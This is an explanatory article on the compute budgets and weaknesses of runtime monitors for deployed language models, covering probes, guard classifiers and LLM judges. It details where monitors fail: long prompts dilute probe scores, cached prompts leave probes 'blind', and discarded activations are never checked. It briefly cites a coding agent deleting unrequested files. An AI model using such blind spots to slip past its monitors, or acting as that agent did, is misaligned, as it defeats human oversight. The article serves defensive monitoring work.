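# Compute budgets for runtime monitoring of deployed language models

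## What a runtime monitor is and how its cost is counted

A runtime monitor is software that checks what a deployed language model is doing while people use it, or shortly afterwards. It scores each request, answer or sequence of actions, and a high score may lead to a refusal, a closer check by a system that uses more compute, or an alert to an engineer. Developers use monitors to catch misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and misbehaviour by the model itself, such as a coding agent deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. They sometimes also use monitors to catch ordinary mistakes.

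A monitor usually has to check every exchange (a user's input and the model's response), and nearly all exchanges are harmless. Running the best available check on all of them could take as much computing power as running the model, so developers have to decide how much computing power to use for monitoring and where to use it.

Runtime monitors come in four main kinds. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads numbers from inside the monitored model instead of its text. A guard classifier is a separate, usually small, language model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. An LLM judge is a capable general-purpose language model given written instructions to assess a conversation or session. A consistency check samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they agree. It is more useful for detecting errors than misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's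 *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of large AI developers, includes probes, trained classifiers and prompted language models among its examples of methods for detecting both misuse and misaligned behaviour.

### Where the computation goes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, a 1,400-word exchange is roughly 2,000 tokens.

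The model processes each token by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by large tables of learned numbers, the model's parameters. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass. The lists that the layers output are called activations. Every token has its own list at each layer, often several thousand numbers long. Normally the model uses the activations and then discards them, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains. A probe adds very little work because it reads activations the model has already computed.

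In a forward pass, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token. Kaplan and colleagues used this count in 2020, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses it. A guard classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, and a monitored model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion. If the guard reads everything the larger model reads and writes, it adds 4/27, or about 15%, to the compute used. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge of the same size as the monitored model could double the compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts about 377,000 operations per token for a probe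 that reads all 46 layers of a model, at 4,096 numbers a layer. That is around one twenty-thousandth of what the 4-billion-parameter guard needs.

The rule is an approximation, and it gets worse as the text gets longer. The fuller formula from Kaplan and colleagues has a second term, for attention, the step that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × (layers) × (tokens in context) × (width)

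Width here is the length of the activation list. In a model of standard shape, N is about 12 × (layers) × (width)², so the second term divided by the first is simply the number of tokens over 12 times the width. With a width of 4,096, attention adds about 4% for a 2,000-token exchange. At 49,000 tokens it doubles the cost. So 2N is fine for a chat message and quite wrong for a coding agent's session of several hundred thousand tokens. (Many large models also send each token through only some of their parameters. For those, N means the parameters in use.)

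A language model reads all the tokens in its prompt in parallel, in a phase called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. During both phases, each layer produces a "key" and a "value" for every token, two lists of numbers that later tokens need for attention. The model keeps these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reread the whole text each time it adds a token. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, which determines the wait for the first token when prompts are long, while the speed of fetching stored numbers from memory limits decode. A guard that reads an exchange and outputs a one-word label does almost all its work in prefill. A judge that writes a page of reasoning before its verdict also does a lot of work in decode, which is slower.

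The cache also makes it practical to monitor an answer as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a classifier that repeatedly scores the exchange, in batches of tokens, while the monitored model is still writing. Suppose that a prompt and its answer each run to 1,000 tokens, and that the classifier checks after every 50 tokens of the answer. Without a cache it would read 30,500 tokens over its 20 checks, and with one it reads 2,000. *Tutti*, a 2026 paper on keeping such caches on solid-state drives, puts the saving from a cache hit in general model serving at up to about 90% of the cost per token. But a cache works only with the model that made it, so a separate guard classifier has to build its own.

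### Blocking during use and reviewing afterwards

Some monitors check an action before it runs, so the system has to wait for the result. In one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks each tool call (a command the agent sends to other software) this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how this mode blocks risky calls and lets safe ones run. If each check took one second and a task needed 200 tool calls, the user would wait more than three extra minutes.

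A blocking monitor therefore has to keep within a time limit as well as a compute budget, and operation counts are a poor guide to time. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025), a paper on catching reasoning models that have started to repeat themselves, reports that a small classifier reading the model's activations took about 5 milliseconds per prediction, while the model took 31 to 41 milliseconds to process one token. The classifier took the same 5 milliseconds whether the activation list held 1,536 numbers or 4,096, which suggests that most of the time went on fixed start-up overhead rather than arithmetic. If it ran after every token while the model waited, it would slow the 7-billion-parameter model in the test by about 13%. Running it about every 32 tokens would add an estimated 0.4%. A production system could probably avoid much of this delay by building the classifier into the model's own computation,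 but that would take extra engineering work.

Other monitors review the record after the model has acted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring of the company's own training and evaluation runs, which aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something concerning. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds doesn't matter. Such a monitor can use whatever chips are idle, read a whole session instead of a fragment, and take several minutes over a hard case, but it can't undo the action. If a model has given someone dangerous instructions, the company can close the account after a later review, but the person may still have the instructions. For a training run that has begun to misbehave, half an hour may or may not be soon enough, depending on what the model can reach in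 the meantime.

### What an overhead percentage means

Compute overhead is the computation used for monitoring, as a percentage of some baseline. The natural baseline is the computation used to run the monitored model, but some papers use others, so figures can look comparable when they aren't.

Anthropic's figures for the extra compute its classifiers use have different baselines. Anthropic gives 23.7% for its first system, a "50% increase" for a later prototype, and roughly 1% for the version that followed. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 50% against the older classifiers, not against the model. If the first system added 23.7% to the model's own computation, the prototype added about 36%. Their paper also lists the final system at 3.5% of the older classifiers' compute, which is about 0.8% of the model's and matches the "roughly 1%" given for the same system.

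The 1% figure applies only to traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to a cheaper line of models, so the same classifier adds a larger percentage to the model's cost. A developer can therefore lower its overhead percentage by making the monitored model more expensive, without improving the monitor.

The overhead percentage also depends on whether the baseline is all inference compute or only the part being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). OpenAI puts its overhead at roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored", which makes the baseline clear. A company that monitored only a tenth of its inference at that rate could truthfully report 2% of the total.

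### Costs outside the percentage

A count of operations leaves out memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, calculate that a model of about 70 billion parameters needs around 40 GiB of key-value cache for a single request of 128,000 tokens. That is half the memory of an 80 GiB H100, a widely used AI chip, before counting the model itself. When a judge of that size reads long agent sessions, memory may limit it well before arithmetic does. Memory also constrains small guards. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) model has 0.8 billion parameters and is meant to run on every request, and its designers treat memory, throughput and false positives as the main constraints.

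The 3.5% excludes the costs of training, engineering and testing. Probes are cheap to train on short prompts, but when Kramár and colleagues trained one on prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory and the cost rose 22-fold. The infrastructure around a classifier also needs engineering and testing. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in it could work as jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) even when the classifier was sound. Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and the top rewards across the testing campaigns ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

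The percentage also doesn't show who pays. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic says it plans to stop charging customers for classifier overhead, which would shift the cost to Anthropic without changing its size.

The largest omission is probably the cost of false alarms, and that depends on how often the monitor is wrong.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

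Most monitors output a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the monitor flags a case. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate, so neither figure means much without the other. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues fixed one side of this trade-off by setting thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. They then compared how many attacks got through.

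Researchers often prefer a single number that doesn't depend on the threshold, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To get it, they move the threshold from one extreme to the other and plot the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate. The area under that curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

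AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it can hide differences that matter in deployment. It averages over all false positive rates, including rates like 20% or 50% that no developer would accept, so two monitors with the same AUROC can differ a great deal at 0.1%. Small test sets also can't measure such low rates precisely. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ten features inside a language model were each treated as a simple monitor for which name the model was about to produce, and all reached an AUROC of 1.00. Each test had only 200 negative examples. Even with no false alarms among them, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 15,000 false alarms per million harmless cases.

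### Why rare harm makes false alarms expensive

The following example is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor. A service handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate (the harmful share of traffic) is 0.01%. Its monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
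| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless exchanges and 90% of harmful ones, but only about one alarm in twelve is real. Harmless exchanges are so much more common that the 0.1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the harmful exchanges the monitor catches.

Suppose a person paid $50 an hour spends five minutes on each alarm. Reviewing 1,090 alarms takes about 91 hours and costs around $4,500, or an hour of work for every harmful exchange found. Serious alarms can take much longer. For its highest-priority alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false positive within 30 minutes. If one person spent 30 minutes on each alarm, the same 1,090 alarms would take 545 hours.

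Computation may cost much less than human review. Suppose each exchange is 2,000 tokens long, and a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. By the 2N rule, a guard with 4 billion parameters could read all one million exchanges in about 11 chip-hours, for about $33. A judge with 400 billion parameters would need about 1,100 chip-hours and cost about $3,300, even if it wrote no reasoning. With the small guard, nearly all the money goes to human review, and halving the false positive rate would save more than $2,000. Halving the miss rate would save no money but would find five more harmful exchanges, which may be worth far more than those savings if the harm is grave enough.

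How to weigh misses against false alarms is a judgement about harm, and the weights are easy to misread when harmful exchanges are rare. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, so the weight of a single error depends on how common harmful exchanges are. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, one miss raises the miss rate by one percentage point, while one false alarm raises the false positive rate by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Their weighting therefore counts one miss as heavily as about 1,000 false alarms.

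Reviewers also get worse as false alarms pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users who had to approve the agent's actions one by one and stopped paying close attention. A reviewer who closes eleven false alarms for every real one is at similar risk, and any real case they dismiss adds to the ten that the monitor missed. To reduce their load, the large judge could read the 1,090 flagged exchanges first, which would cost about $4 at the prices above. If it cleared nine in ten of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, people would have 190 cases left to read, which would take about 16 hours.

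## Activation probes

Of the four kinds of monitor, an activation probe adds the least computation, because it reuses numbers that the monitored model has already produced.

### Training and running a linear probe

The simplest design is a linear probe. It has one learned weight for every number in a token's activation list, plus a constant called the bias. For each token, it multiplies every activation by its weight and adds everything up:

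score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations at one layer of width d, and b is the bias. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into an estimated probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50%, +3 means about 95% and −3 means about 5%. If the probe uses several layers, it concatenates their activations and has one weight for each activation.

To train a probe, a developer needs exchanges labeled harmful or harmless. The developer runs each exchange through the monitored model, collects the activations and adjusts the probe's weights until its estimates fit the labels, leaving the monitored model unchanged. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A harmful exchange that the probe rates 90% likely to be harmful adds 0.11 to the total, while one it rates 1%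 likely adds 4.6, so confident mistakes count most.

The training set for a probe can be small. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 examples to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training took little enough compute that they could repeat it from 100 random starting points for each probe design and keep the best result. The choice of design affected the errors about 13 times as much as the choice of starting point.

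Cunningham and colleagues took their labels from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, so their probe learned to imitate a monitor that uses far more compute. They trained on about a quarter of their available exchanges because adding more didn't improve the probe.

### The arithmetic cost

For a model with L layers of width d, the joined list has L × d entries. Each entry needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe performs 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues get 377,000 operations by applying this formula to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The 4-billion-parameter classifier in their comparison is Gemma 3 4B.

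The dimensions in that example appear to be wrong. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) supports the model sizes, with about 27 billion and 3.9 billion parameters for the text parts of the two models, but its architecture section doesn't list layers or widths. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a guide on Google's developer blog, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376 for the 27B model. With those dimensions, the probe would need about 667,000 operations per token, 77% more than in the example. The 4-billion-parameter classifier would still need 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, and the probe would add about 0.0012% to the monitored model's own computation.

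Most of the better probes aren't strictly linear. Those of Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation list through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. At Gemma's width, this takes about 1.1 million operations for the activations from one of the model's layers, more than a linear probe needs for all 62 layers. That is still tiny compared with the model's own computation. Even a thousand linear probes, each reading every layer, would add only about 1.2% to it.

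### From token scores to one verdict

A probe produces a score for every token, but the developer needs one decision about the whole text. Suppose that harmless tokens score −1, that a harmful passage of ten tokens scores +3 on each, and that the monitor flags any text whose combined score is above 0. (These numbers are invented.)

Taking the mean of the token scores, the obvious way to combine them, can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. For example, if each harmful token scores +3 and each harmless token scores −1, a 20-token prompt with 10 harmful tokens has a mean of (10 × 3 − 10 × 1)/20 = +1, and a monitor with a threshold of 0 flags it. A 1,000-token prompt with the same passage has a mean of (30 − 990)/1,000 = −0.96, and the monitor misses it. The harmless tokens outweigh this passage in any prompt longer than 40 tokens.

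A moving average gives more weight to recent tokens. After each token, the probe computes

new average = α × score + (1 − α) × old average

and the verdict depends on the highest value the average reaches. With α = 0.5, the setting that Kramár and colleagues tested, the latest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The average reaches almost +3 by the end of the harmful passage, however long the rest of the text is.

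An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It computes two numbers for every token, a relevance r and a value v, and takes a weighted mean:

verdict = Σ e^r × v / Σ e^r

Most versions have several heads, each with its own way of computing relevance and value, and add up their results. If harmful tokens have a relevance of 5 and the others 0, each harmful token counts 148 times as much as a harmless one, which is enough for the probe to detect the harmful passage among 1,000 tokens. But every harmless token still has some weight, so past about 4,500 tokens the harmless ones together outweigh the harmful ones and the probe misses the passage.

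Kramár and colleagues introduced the MultiMax probe, which adds up each head's highest value, so extra harmless text can't dilute the score. But one harmless token with an abnormally high score is enough to flag the whole text, and a long text is more likely to contain one.

As a compromise, the maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. The table shows the results of all five methods on the invented scores. The last column is for harmless text with one stray token that scores +4 and has a relevance of 0, so any positive number there is a false alarm.

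| Method | Harmful passage in 20 tokens | In 1,000 tokens | In 100,000 tokens | Harmless text, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Moving average, highest value | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Attention | +3.0 | +1.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Maximum, one head | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | −0.5 |

Only the rolling means classify every case correctly, but the example favors them because the harmful passage fills the window exactly. If only two tokens were harmful, the best window would average −0.2 and the monitor would miss them. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attention weights inside each window, which would raise the result to +2.9. But a stray token with high relevance could then cause a false alarm.

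### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues found much the same pattern in real prompts. They inserted requests for help with cyberattacks into very long prompts of source code, placing each request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. They also built harmless prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes in the next table were trained only on short prompts, except the one in the last row.

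| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

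The mean and attention probes do fairly well on short attacks but miss nearly all the long ones. The attention probe clearly flags too little, since it missed 88% of attacks and raised no false alarms, although one passage in the paper attributes its poor results to flagging too much. Probes that rely on a maximum catch almost all attacks but raise many more false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, perhaps because each extra head adds another chance of a stray high score.

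The rolling-means probe does best among those trained on short prompts, but its false positive rate of 1.2% would mean 12,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts of this length. When the researchers moved the threshold by giving misses a fifth of their original weight, the false positive rate on long prompts fell to 0.4%, but the share of long attacks missed rose to 10%. At either threshold, a developer would probably want to check flagged prompts with a more accurate monitor rather than refuse them outright.

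Monitors that read text can also miss attacks in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model instructed to look for cyberattacks, missed 55% of the same long attacks.

The alternative is to put long prompts in the training set, which works, as the last row of the table shows. Missed attacks fell from 3.0% to 1.3% with about the same false alarm rate, measured on at most a few hundred prompts. This approach caused the 22-fold rise in training costs. At the width of Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the team had to build special software to move them in and out of the chips' memory.

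A 22-fold increase matters more to a developer who wants to try many probe designs than to one who wants a single probe. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. They started it from an attention probe, but it arrived at designs that take a maximum over tokens. The best of these missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of the long harmless prompts.

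### Judging an answer while the model writes it

The Gemini probes in that study read only the user's prompt. A probe that also monitors the answer is harder to train because it must classify the exchange after every token, before the answer is complete, while the training labels cover whole exchanges. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about chemistry, and one of them goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the paragraph.

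Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They smoothed the scores by averaging each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They also changed how much each position counts towards the training loss:

loss = Σ weight × cross-entropy, where weight = e^(smoothed score / τ) / Σ e^(smoothed score / τ)

The sums run over all positions in the exchange. The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

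In an exchange with just two positions, an opening with a smoothed score of −4 and a later passage with +2, the opening gets about 0.25% of the weight and the later passage gets the rest. If the label is "harmful", scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss, and the probe can learn from the passage that contains the harm. If the label is "harmless", the +2 is a false alarm, and its large weight means training pushes it down hard. This asymmetry suits a monitor that can stop an answer, because a single flag anywhere blocks everything after it.

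The test of the probe used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past Claude's safeguards. The smoothing and the weighting each reduced successful attacks, and combining them worked best. The probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of attacks through, and probes that read fewer layers let more through. The test cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it can't show whether the probe would work on the very long prompts that defeated some of the Gemini probes. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

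Training a probe is more awkward when it reads every layer, because there are far more activations to handle. With Gemma 3 27B's dimensions, one 2,000-token exchange produces about 1.3 gigabytes of activations across all layers, compared with 22 megabytes for a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing the activations during training, while Kramár and colleagues, who read one layer, recommend saving them to disk.

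Once a probe is trained, it needs very little memory to follow an answer as it grows. In use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token window with a moving average, which means storing one number instead of 16. An attention probe might seem to need all the earlier tokens again at every step, but Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. Each head keeps its current weighted mean and the logarithm of the total weight so far. When a token arrives, the head computes that token's share of the new total, β, and updates the mean:

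new mean = old mean + β × (value of new token − old mean)

It can then throw the token's activations away.

### Running a probe in a live service

The software that runs language models for many users is optimized for speed and isn't normally designed to give other programs access to the activations. Extracting them can add much more overhead than the probe's arithmetic.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that can run a probe inline or asynchronously. In inline mode, generation waits for the probe's result before producing the next token. In asynchronous mode, the activations go into a queue, and the probe processes them while generation continues. For an inline probe, the developer can set a time limit and choose whether generation continues or stops when the probe exceeds it. Stopping is safer against misuse, but it allows a fault in the probe to interrupt the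 service.

An asynchronous probe doesn't make the model wait, but it can fall behind. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model, with a queue that held four tokens. When the library discarded activations that didn't fit, the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 tokens. When the library made the model wait instead, the probe processed every token, but throughput fell by 53%. If the discarded tokens include a short harmful passage, no method of combining scores can recover it.

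Khatri measured the overhead only on a laptop processor running GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Running eight small neural-network probes inline increased the time per token by 1.28 milliseconds, or about 2.7%. The percentage could be higher on a modern chip, because the model would process each token faster and the library would have to copy activations off the chip before the probes could read them.

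vLLM, a widely used serving program, combines tokens from different users' requests in a single forward pass and changes the mixture at every step, so Undercurrent has to work out each time which activations belong to which request. An inline probe that makes vLLM wait delays every request in the batch. In some models, the obvious place to read activations holds only part of the sum that the probe needs, so a probe connected there would give meaningless scores without any error message.

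Making activations available can also slow the serving software, depending on how the probe is connected. Serving programs often record a fixed sequence of chip operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it for each token, which avoids the delay of launching every operation separately. The standard tool for reading activations doesn't work during a replay, so it turns the graphs off. *ProbeX*, an open-source project that tests probes on live servers, found that this increased the time per token by 194% in vLLM and 76% in SGLang, two serving programs, with one request running at a time. A custom operation that copies the activations from within the recorded graph added roughly 0%.

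Caching can prevent a probe from reading part of a prompt. When many prompts share an opening, such as a company's standard instructions or a long document, the server reuses the stored keys and values and skips the computation for that part, so it produces no activations for those tokens. If the whole prompt is in the cache, the server recomputes only the last token. A probe that reads just that token works as before, but *ProbeX* found that probes reading tokens inside the prompt were "94.4% blind" on a workload with shared openings. Forcing the server to recompute everything restored the missing activations but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

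Probes that keep a running score may allow a fix that uses fewer resources. The activations for the start of a prompt don't depend on what comes after it, so the server could save the probe's score with the cached keys and values and resume from it when another request reuses them. This would require storing only a few numbers per cached prompt, but developers would have to add it to the serving software, and every change to the probe would make the saved scores obsolete.

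Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, which shifts the activations slightly. In the ProbeX tests, probes kept working under four common compression methods. Crude rounding to four bits broke one probe that detects private information, lowering its AUROC by 0.23.

### Reusing draft modules and sparse features

Two designs from 2026 reuse components that a developer may already have. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) uses the small module that some models have for speculative decoding. The module drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. The module is typically a single layer and keeps its own cache of keys and values for the whole text.

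Zhang and colleagues classify a text by putting a learned vector where the add-on expects the next token. The add-on processes this artificial token, attending to everything in its cache, and passes the result to a linear classifier. For a model of width 4,096, the method trains only about 8,200 parameters, half for the artificial token and half for the classifier. The artificial token doesn't stay in the cache, so it doesn't affect the drafting.

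For a text of n tokens, the new method's computation grows roughly as d² + nd, compared with about 100 × nd for a MultiMax probe with a 100-unit network. The new method therefore needs much less computation to give one verdict on a long text. Giving a verdict after every token would take more, because each verdict runs the add-on again. On a model with 50 layers, running it after every token would add very roughly 2% to the model's computation.

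Zhang and colleagues' method matched or beat MultiMax in half of the 16 combinations of model and task they tried. On harmful prompts in several languages, with Qwen3.5-27B as the monitored model, it reached 78.2% accuracy, against 74.5% and 67.3% for two 8-billion-parameter guard classifiers. The results on unfamiliar data may be more interesting. When the researchers tested probes trained on Qwen3.5-9B with a different collection of prompts, MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while the new method scored 79.0%. However, the tests used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and accuracy near 80% on such a set gives little idea of how a monitor would perform at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

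The method also depends on the quality of the add-on. With MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose add-on was trained after the main model was finished, the method did worse than a basic probe at recognising whether the model had explored several lines of reasoning.

*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder. This separately trained network converts each activation list into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features match a recognisable idea, such as a special offer or a complaint. GateWatch picks a handful, records whether each is active, and combines the results with logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT. One of its probes uses a single OR between two features to decide whether a support ticket belongs to IT or HR.

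Across 24 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, GateWatch's rules used 3.8 features on average and reached 80.5% accuracy. A probe using all 16,384 features from one layer reached 81.7%, and the best ordinary probes reached 83.8%. GateWatch had an advantage because it could choose features from any layer and token, while the probes used only the last token at layer 20. Under the same restriction, it trailed the full-feature probe by 7.6 points. It did well when the answer depended on particular ideas in the text, as with spam, and poorly when the answer depended on how two statements relate. That could be a serious weakness in a misuse monitor, since many dangerous requests resemble legitimate ones and differ mainly in how their parts fit together.

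The case for GateWatch is stronger when a developer wants to run many monitors at once. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of them alongside the model on one chip, reading all layers and tokens, and kept 97–98% of normal throughput. Linear probes with the same efficient reading method kept 95–96%. Small neural networks and full sparse-autoencoder probes kept only 66–81%, partly because their weights and stored data took memory that the server would otherwise use for requests. Many of the 1,000 probes were artificial, so the test measured speed, not accuracy. A developer also needs a sparse autoencoder for the exact model in use, and training one is a large job if nobody has published it.

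### Why each model needs its own probe

A probe's weights only make sense for the model whose activations it was trained on. Another model may have a different width, in which case the weights won't fit. If the widths match, the 500th number in the activation vector will mean something different, because each model develops its own internal representations during training. Khatri warns that probes may also get worse with new checkpoints of the same model (versions saved after further training) or with changes to the prompt format. When Cunningham and colleagues moved from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 to a system guarding Sonnet 4.5, the new system's probe read Sonnet 4.5's own activations.

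Rebuilding a probe for a new model takes little computation. If a developer reuses 3,175 labelled prompts of 10,000 tokens each, running them through a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 chip-hours by the 2N rule, or less than $4 at the prices used earlier. But the developer also has to connect the probe to the new model's serving software, set a new threshold on ordinary traffic and repeat the tests against attackers. Those steps take staff time at every model release.

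Activation probes require access to the model's internals. A company that uses someone else's model through an API usually receives only text, so it can't run a probe, however little compute it would take.

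## Classifiers and judges that read the text

A company that receives only a model's text can monitor it by sending each exchange to a second model, and it can keep that monitor when it switches to a new main model. Guard classifiers and LLM judges both work this way. They differ in size, training and how much they write before giving a verdict, but the categories overlap. Most guards began as general language models, and some newer ones reason before answering. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of these systems, covers both a Meta guard with 22 million parameters and an OpenAI guard with 120 billion.

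A guard can give its verdict in one forward pass. The monitoring software puts the exchange into a template that ends where the label should go, and the guard computes a score for each token that could come next. If "unsafe" scores u and "safe" scores s, the estimated probability of harm is

e^u / (e^u + e^s)

and the developer can put the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. A judge that rates exchanges from 1 to 10 allows only nine thresholds. The developer may find that one setting flags 0.5% of harmless traffic and the next flags 0.02%, with nothing in between.

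Small models, at least, judge text more accurately when they write out some reasoning before the verdict. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, was 77.6% accurate at deciding whether film reviews were positive when given bare instructions, and 91.5% accurate when it reasoned first. On a harder task, choosing among several emotions, reasoning raised its accuracy from 45% to 56%, while a classifier that read the same model's activations reached 88%. These tasks don't involve misuse, but the results suggest that a small general model with a prompt is a poor judge of anything subtle. A developer who wants a text monitor that uses little compute will usually have to train one.

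### What the second model costs

Suppose the monitored model has N parameters and the monitor has M. The exchange has T tokens, the monitor's instructions take up I tokens, and it writes R tokens of reasoning. By the 2N rule, one check of the finished exchange adds

overhead ≈ (M / N) × (I + T + R) / T

The table applies this to an invented case, a monitored model with 100 billion parameters and an exchange of 2,000 tokens.

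| Monitor | Parameters | Instructions (tokens) | Reasoning (tokens) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard | 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Larger guard with a written policy | 8 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 12% |
| Judge, verdict only | 30 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 45% |
| Judge with reasoning | 30 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Judge as large as the monitored model | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200% |

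Caching the instructions, which are the same for every exchange, brings the last row down to 150%. The judge still has to generate new reasoning for each exchange, in the slower decode phase. API providers usually charge several times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

Instructions and reasoning add proportionally more computation when the exchange is short. For a 200-token exchange, the 30-billion-parameter judge with reasoning would use 330% as much computation as the model it monitors, because its instructions and reasoning are together ten times as long as the exchange. At 20,000 tokens, the same judge uses 33% as much. A guard with no instructions and no reasoning uses the same percentage at any length, until the exchange is long enough for attention to add significant computation.

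How often the monitor checks matters most for agents. In a session of 200 tool calls that each add 1,000 tokens, a judge that reads the session once, at the end, reads 200,000 tokens. If it checks before every call and rereads everything so far, it reads about 20 million. A cache reduces that to 200,000, but the judge then has to keep the whole session in memory while the agent works, which would take more than 60 GiB for a 70-billion-parameter judge at the rate given earlier. If the developer instead shows the judge only the last five calls each time, it reads about a million tokens and needs little memory, but it would miss any plan that unfolds over more than five calls. Even 300 tokens of reasoning per check adds 60,000 tokens of decode over 200 checks.

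### Delay and memory

Running a guard before the main model makes the user wait for both. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed this arrangement with Llama 3.2 3B as the main model and 2,000 prompts of at most 512 tokens, processed one at a time.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak chip memory |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 (0.78 billion parameters) | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
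| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123 ms | 22.8 GB |

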